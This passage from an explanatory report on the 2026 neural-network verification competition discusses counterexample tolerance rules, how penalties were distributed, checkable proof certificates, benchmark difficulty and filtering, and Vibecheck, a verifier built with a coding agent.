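For example, the small classifier at ε = 0.11249 has a positive margin everywhere in the square, so a verifier can correctly prove the property. But with a tolerance of 0.0001 on the output, the input with a margin of 0.00008 would pass as a counterexample. A tolerance of 0.0001 on the inputs would have a larger effect, because it would allow changes of up to 0.11259, where the margin falls to −0.00072.

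The organisers encountered this problem while preparing the 2025 report. In a November message to the participants, *Finalizing VNN-COMP'25 report*, Wu (2025) explained that some inputs were valid counterexamples on one machine but caused no violation on another. The organisers therefore published two sets of results, one with zero tolerance and one with a small tolerance. The rankings differed only in that NNV and nnenum swapped fifth and sixth place, as mentioned earlier.

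For 2026 the organisers wrote a new rule. They run every submitted input through fixed versions of the reference software and sort the result into one of three groups:

- **Correct:** the input and the resulting output both satisfy the counterexample specification exactly.
- **Correct with tolerance:** the input satisfies it exactly, but the output misses a limit by at most 0.0001.
- **Incorrect:** everything else, including any input that lies even slightly outside the allowed set.

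A counterexample in the middle group earns full points but can't make another tool lose its points for a proof. At ε = 0.11249, one tool could therefore earn ten points for proving the property while another earns ten for "refuting" it. This is a reasonable compromise because the organisers can't tell a careless sat claim from a real counterexample that their own software rounded the wrong way.

The rule doesn't fully remove the dependence on hardware. The organisers run the check on the processor of the machine each team chose, so two teams with different machines could still get different results for the same borderline input. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that no fixed procedure can make the verdict in such cases independent of the software and hardware.

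### Where the 2026 penalties came from

Eight of the 13 tools received penalties in the regular track. The per-benchmark tables show where:

| Tool | Penalties | Benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Agate | 955 | 17 benchmarks, including 661 on safeNLP |
| NeuralSAT | 94 | safeNLP 86, SoundnessBench 8 |
| nnenum | 58 | safeNLP 54, MalBeWare 2, ACAS Xu 1, cersyve 1 |
| SuperSimple | 14 | SAT ReLU |
| ACT | 10 | distorted MNIST digits 7, ACAS Xu 3 |
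| SobolBox | 2 | cGAN |
| CORA | 1 | SAT ReLU |
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | SoundnessBench |

These numbers don't rank the tools by soundness. Agate's developer attributes its invalid counterexamples to a last-minute bug in the code that writes them to a file. Agate got no credit for any counterexample, so this bug probably explains most of its 955 penalties. A user could have found the fault by running the network on the counterexamples, whereas a false proof would have been much harder to notice.

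On ACAS Xu, other tools found counterexamples to 47 of the 186 properties and proved the remaining 139. ACT got credit for 46 counterexamples, so at most one of its three penalties concerns a false property. At least two must therefore be for invalid counterexamples to true properties.

NeuralSAT's 86 penalties on safeNLP are harder to explain. The benchmark has 418 true properties, and NeuralSAT got credit for proving 390 of them. At most 28 penalties can concern the remaining true properties, so at least 58 concern false ones. On a false property, a tool can receive a penalty for claiming a proof or for submitting an invalid counterexample, and the 2026 report doesn't specify which.

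The stricter check of inputs is one possible cause. An attack often pushes an input to the edge of the allowed box, where rounding can move it outside. For example, the 32-bit floating-point number closest to 0.1 is about 0.1000000015. If the limit is 0.1 and a tool writes out this number in full, the input exceeds the limit by about a billionth. The 2025 and 2026 reports list the same version of NeuralSAT's code, so the organisers' rules may have changed while the tool did not. But the code could also contain a real error, and determining the cause would require the submitted files.

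The cause of these penalties matters because they changed the ranking. NeuralSAT scored zero on both safeNLP and SoundnessBench. If it had answered "unknown" in those 94 cases, it would have earned 89.2 and 50.9 points on them, respectively. Its total would have been about 1,866, putting it third, ahead of PyRAT (1,813.6).

### Proofs that a second program can check

A verifier could remove most of these doubts by recording its proof in a form that a much simpler program can check. For the small classifier at ε = 0.1, this record is very short. The earlier proof treated x1 ≤ x2 and x1 ≥ x2 as separate cases. In the second case, the margin is −3x1 + 5x2 − 0.1, and adding three times −x1 ≥ −0.6 to five times x2 ≥ 0.4 shows that the margin is at least 0.1. The first case works the same way, by adding x1 ≥ 0.4 to x2 ≥ 0.4.

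The verifier only has to record the split and the multipliers, which are 1 and 1 in the first case and 3 and 5 in the second. The checker confirms that the two cases cover every input, then multiplies the inequalities by these numbers and adds them up. It can use exact fractions, which avoids rounding errors. The check is valid however the verifier found the multipliers, even if its search contained bugs.

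Farkas' lemma guarantees that multipliers like these exist whenever a linear problem has no solution. Isac, Barrett and colleagues used it in *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022) to add proof records to Marabou. Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer, two of whom develop NeuralSAT, have since published *Generating and Checking DNN Verification Proofs*.

The size of a proof depends mainly on the number of cases. If every split divides one case into two, a proof with k splits ends with k + 1 cases, and each needs its own multipliers. TwoSafe needed 168,798 splits for one property of an ACAS Xu network. A proof of that length with 1,000 eight-byte multipliers per case would take up about 1.35 gigabytes. That is manageable for one property but not for thousands, which is why researchers want to make proofs smaller.

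A checker can confirm only what the proof record describes. If the record defines the network over real numbers, the checked proof does not account for any rounding differences in the deployed network. The checker must also read the network and specification files correctly, but it is far easier to inspect than a verifier that runs thousands of cases at once on a graphics card.

The competition's organisers have a longer-term goal of requiring proofs for all unsat answers. Under that rule, SobolBox could no longer earn points for its estimates, and ACT would have to provide its proofs of all 200 ViT properties.

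## Are the benchmarks still hard enough to measure progress?

In 2026, α,β-CROWN settled 3,164 of the 3,373 instances in the regular track (94%) and Vibecheck settled 3,108 (92%), which leaves little room to show that a future tool is better. The track still separates strong tools from weak ones, since SuperSimple, a deliberately basic verifier, settled only 1,551 (46%). Whether the track can separate next year's best tools from this year's depends on a few benchmarks, mostly ones whose proposers removed the easy instances.

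### What a simple verifier can settle

Konstantin Kaulen wrote SuperSimple as a baseline. It first searches for a counterexample with projected gradient descent. If it finds none, it tries to prove the property with CROWN, which uses the straight-line bounds described earlier, and then with α-CROWN, which adjusts their slopes to tighten the bounds. If that also fails, SuperSimple returns "unknown" without ever splitting the problem into cases.

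Kaulen gives several purposes for the tool in a description that Ladner and colleagues reproduce. It shows how much people without special expertise or large computers can verify. If it is faster than a sophisticated verifier on some benchmark, that verifier probably does unnecessary work or has poor settings. And if it solves almost all of a benchmark, that benchmark is little use for measuring further progress.

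Most of the 24 regular benchmarks pass this last test. SuperSimple's total of 665.3 points means that it scored 90 or more on at most seven of them. It did much better at finding counterexamples than at proving properties:

| | SuperSimple | α,β-CROWN | SuperSimple's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterexamples | 1,007 | 1,182 | 85% |
| Proofs | 544 | 1,982 | 27% |

Most counterexamples in the track are therefore easy to find, and tools differ mainly in what they can prove. The largest benchmark, safeNLP, contributes a lot to this pattern because 662 of its 1,080 properties are false.

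### Where the best tool can still improve

α,β-CROWN missed 56 points. It lost 38.5 of them on ViT, because of ACT's claimed proofs, and 17 on SoundnessBench, where Vibecheck did better. It lost only half a point on the other 22 benchmarks combined, so no other tool was noticeably better on any of them.

It solved every instance of at least four benchmarks: NN4Sys, cersyve, LSNC-ReLU and SAT ReLU. A better verifier couldn't score higher on these 386 instances, because speed within the time limit earns no points. They are still useful for testing new tools.

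More than half of the 209 instances that α,β-CROWN left unsolved are probably in two benchmarks, ViT and CIFAR100. ViT accounts for 77 of them. On CIFAR100, α,β-CROWN proved 127 of 200 properties, and the proposers say that around 18% of the instances have known adversarial examples, so roughly 37 probably remain unsolved. The α,β-CROWN team proposed both benchmarks and chose their instances to be difficult.

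### Removing the easy instances

A proposer can make a benchmark harder by dropping the instances that a fast method settles. The small two-input classifier shows how much the remaining set depends on that method. Suppose the instances are robustness queries around (0.5, 0.5) with many radii. Plain intervals prove robustness at every radius below 0.09, and an attack that tries the corners of the square succeeds from 0.1125 upwards. Filtering with these two methods leaves only the radii in between. If the proposer uses straight-line bounds instead of intervals, nothing is left, because those bounds prove robustness at every radius below 0.1125.

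The α,β-CROWN team filtered ViT and CIFAR100 in different ways:

| | ViT | CIFAR100 |
|---|---|---|
| Easy proofs | removed if a CROWN-like method succeeds | removed if CROWN succeeds |
| Known counterexamples | removed if an attack with 100 steps and 1,000 restarts succeeds | a small share kept (around 18% of instances) |
| Selection | 100 random images for each of two networks | 100 random images for each of two networks |
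| Time limit | 100 seconds | 100 seconds |

The CIFAR100 benchmark retains some counterexamples to help expose unsound verifiers. The ViT benchmark has hardly any left, so it tests almost only the ability to prove properties.

α,β-CROWN proved 63.5% of the CIFAR100 instances, but this understates the networks' certified accuracy on correctly classified images because the benchmark leaves out images that CROWN had already proved. If CROWN had proved half of the correctly classified images, for example, the total proved would be about 50% + 0.5 × 63.5%, or 82% of them. The share that CROWN actually proved may be high, because the team also used CROWN to train these networks.

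The filter also ties both benchmarks to one family of methods. CROWN is the starting point of α,β-CROWN, so the remaining instances are the ones for which α,β-CROWN's developers needed their later improvements. This doesn't necessarily favour α,β-CROWN, because the filter also removes many instances it would certainly have solved. But the benchmarks now measure how far a tool gets beyond CROWN rather than how much it can verify. The filter also puts SuperSimple at a disadvantage, because it removes the instances that SuperSimple's first proof method can solve. SuperSimple would probably look much better on an unfiltered sample of images.

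A proposer can limit these problems by publishing how many instances the filter removed and adding a small random sample of unfiltered ones. The filtered instances would show which tool is best on hard instances, and the random sample would show how often hard instances occur.

### Making the same function harder to verify

Linhan Li and ThanhVu Nguyen argue that many existing benchmarks have become ineffective because their instances are too easy or too hard and their networks are too similar. Their program, ReLUSplitter, makes existing instances harder by turning stable ReLUs, which need no splitting, into unstable ones, without changing the function the network computes.

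The small classifier can illustrate the idea. At ε = 0.1, the sum s = x1 + x2 lies between 0.8 and 1.2, so ReLU(s) is stable. But for every s,

s = ReLU(s − 1) − ReLU(1 − s) + 1

because one of the two ReLUs is always zero and the other gives the distance from s to 1. A program can therefore replace ReLU(s) with

ReLU(ReLU(s − 1) − ReLU(1 − s) + 1)

without changing the output for any input. The outer ReLU is still stable, but s − 1 and 1 − s both range from −0.2 to 0.2, so the network now has two more unstable ReLUs.

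This is enough to make a verifier fail if it uses straight-line bounds without splitting. On the original network, such a verifier proves that the margin is at least 0.1, and the worst input is (0.6, 0.4), where s = 1. On the rewritten network, the upper line for ReLU(1 − s) is 0.1 at that point, although the ReLU itself is zero. The verifier has to subtract this 0.1, so its lower bound on the margin falls to 0 and the proof fails. If it splits the problem at s = 1, both new ReLUs become stable and the bound returns to 0.1, but the verifier then has to examine two cases instead of one to prove the same property.

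The ReLUSplitter benchmark contains 120 instances, with 20 specifications and 104 networks. Some instances are originals from ACAS Xu and three older sets of image problems, and the rest are rewritten versions of them. These counts would fit 20 originals on four networks, with five rewritten versions of each. Li and Nguyen allow three times as much time for the rewritten instances as for the originals, so they evidently expect rewriting to have a large effect on running time. Anyone can measure that effect for a particular verifier by comparing its running times on each original and the corresponding rewritten versions.

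This method provides harder problems without requiring new networks or specifications, but the difficulty is artificial. A developer could write a routine that recognises pairs like ReLU(s − 1) and ReLU(1 − s) and merges them again. This would raise the tool's score without making it better at verifying ordinarily trained networks. A rewritten ACAS Xu network also gives the same advice as the original, so engineers learn nothing new about aircraft from the harder proof.

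### Problems that are hard without rewriting

Challenging Certified Training uses networks that are difficult to verify as they are. Kaulen trained six image classifiers with the certified-training method MTL-IBP. He then ran α,β-CROWN in its standard configuration on 10,000 test images for each network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image:

| Dataset and ε | Network | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timeouts |
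|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CNN-7 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 658 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 85.37% | 60.28% | 1,433 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CNN-7 | 57.19% | 35.49% | 134 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 57.74% | 34.60% | 132 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | CNN-7 | 41.21% | 27.81% | 236 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 41.89% | 28.35% | 401 |

CNN-7 is a convolutional network, and the wide version has more units in each layer. Of the 60,000 checks, 2,994 (4.99%) timed out after 1,000 seconds each, and these timeouts alone took almost 35 days of computation. Kaulen argues that better training methods have limited practical value if nobody can prove the resulting guarantees with a reasonable amount of computation.

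The two CIFAR-10 networks at 8/255 have the largest radius but the fewest timeouts. One likely reason is that training for a larger radius makes a network's behaviour easier to capture with simple bounds, though it also makes the network much less accurate. The wide network at 2/255 has the highest standard accuracy and by far the most timeouts, so it is the most interesting of the six for developers of verifiers if the goal is accurate networks with guarantees.

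Kaulen sorted the images for each network by how long α,β-CROWN had needed and drew ten:

| Time α,β-CROWN needed | Images per network | Total |
|---|---|---|
| up to 10 seconds | 2 | 12 |
| 10 to 100 seconds | 2 | 12 |
| 100 to 1,000 seconds | 3 | 18 |
| more than 1,000 seconds (timeout) | 3 | 18 |

Timeouts make up 30% of the benchmark but only 5% of the original checks on the full set of images. A tool that solved everything except the timeouts would score 70% on the benchmark and 95% on the full set. The benchmark gives more weight to the cases where tools can still improve, which suits its purpose.

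This kind of sampling also has an advantage over a simple filter, because it keeps easy instances and readers know how the proposer drew each group. With the size of every group, they could estimate a tool's success rate on all the images by weighting each group's result by its size. The weights would differ a lot between networks, since each sampled timeout represents 44 images for the wide network at 8/255 but 478 for the one at 2/255. The estimate would be very rough, though, with only three timeouts per network.

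### A verifier written with a coding agent

Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University created Vibecheck in two months with Claude Code, a program in which an AI model writes and runs code. They mostly used the model Opus 4.8. Both also work on nnenum, a verifier that Bak introduced in a 2021 paper. In 2026 Vibecheck scored almost five times as many points as nnenum.

Vibecheck shows that two people with experience in the field can now turn published methods into a leading tool very quickly. It combines other researchers' published methods, including zonotopes, integer programming and α-CROWN-style slope adjustment, with a branch-and-bound solver for graphics cards that its developers call "maybe new". It therefore isn't evidence that the agent discovered a better approach to verification.

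Public benchmarks are well suited to developing verification tools with AI agents. They come with networks, specifications and time limits, and the organisers publish every tool's results from earlier years. A developer can let an agent change the tool, run it on the benchmarks, compare its answers with those of older tools and try again. Most of the 2026 benchmarks were already public in 2025, so a tool developed this way could become very good at them without being equally good at other problems. Human programmers can also overfit, and several teams tune their tools for individual benchmarks, but an agent can go through many more rounds in the same time.

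Some results suggest that Vibecheck isn't just fitted to old problems. It scored 574 of 600 points in the extended track, where four of the six benchmarks were new in 2026. It lost only 26 points in total, so it must have scored at least 74 on each of the new benchmarks. It also received no penalties in the regular track. However, the new benchmarks were public before teams submitted their tools, so the developers could have tested Vibecheck on them.

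A convincing test would freeze the tool first and create the instances afterwards. The easiest version would use existing generators, such as those for the Collins Aerospace and SAT ReLU benchmarks, with new random seeds. A harder version would use newly trained networks for familiar tasks, and the hardest would use tasks that no benchmark has covered.

The test needs to compare verifiers, because new instances may simply be harder. If Vibecheck's success rate fell from 92% to 80% while α,β-CROWN's fell from 94% to 91%, that would suggest Vibecheck depended more on the public benchmarks. If both fell by ten points, the new instances would probably just be harder. The number of instances also matters, because at a success rate of 92%, the 95% margin of error is about 3.8 points with 200 random instances and 1.7 points with 1,000.

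The organisers could check the answers at the same time by planting counterexamples in some of the new networks, as SoundnessBench does. This would be useful for any verifier, especially one whose developers may not have read all its code closely.

### Comparing one year with another

The competition's relative scores don't measure how much verifiers have improved since the previous year. Even if α,β-CROWN solved another 50 instances on benchmarks where it already leads, its score would stay the same. The highest possible total also rose from 1,600 points in 2025 to 2,400 in 2026 because the regular track grew.

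A tool's rank can also be misleading. Kaulen and colleagues report that NeuralSAT came second in 2025. It came fourth in 2026, although its listed code hadn't changed. It lost one place because Vibecheck entered and the other because of penalties.

Counting solved instances measures progress better than comparing scores, but only if the instances stay the same. A benchmark's instances can change while its name doesn't, as the reduced CIFAR100 benchmark shows. Changes in the counterexample rules or in a team's choice of machine can also affect the count.

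Ladner and colleagues mention scored benchmarks to track progress from year to year as an idea for future competitions. Such a set would need fixed networks, specifications and time limits, many instances that current tools can't solve, and a count of solved instances instead of a relative score. If the success rate started at 94%, it could rise by only six percentage points.

Even if the instances stay the same, faster hardware could look like progress in verification. The organisers can separate the effects of hardware and software by running an old version of a tool on the new machines. Suppose the 2026 version of a verifier solves 60 of 100 instances on the old machine and 68 on a new machine, and a later version solves 80 on that new machine. Then 8 of the 20 additional solutions come from the hardware and 12 from the software.

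Measuring radii could keep a tracking set useful for longer than counting solved instances at one radius. For each image, the organisers would record the largest radius at which any tool proves robustness and the smallest at which any tool finds a counterexample. Progress would narrow the gap between the two. For the small classifier, interval bounds prove robustness up to a radius of 0.09, and straight-line bounds prove it up to the true limit of 0.1125, which closes the gap. For large networks, the gap would probably stay open for years. The traffic-sign benchmark already does a coarse version of this by testing each of its nine images at five radii, from 1 to 15 brightness steps.

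Developers could still tune their tools to a fixed public set. To measure this, the organisers could draw two sets of the same size at random from the same collection, keep one secret and run every tool on both each year. If tools improved much faster on the public set, the difference would show how much of the apparent progress came from adapting to known problems.
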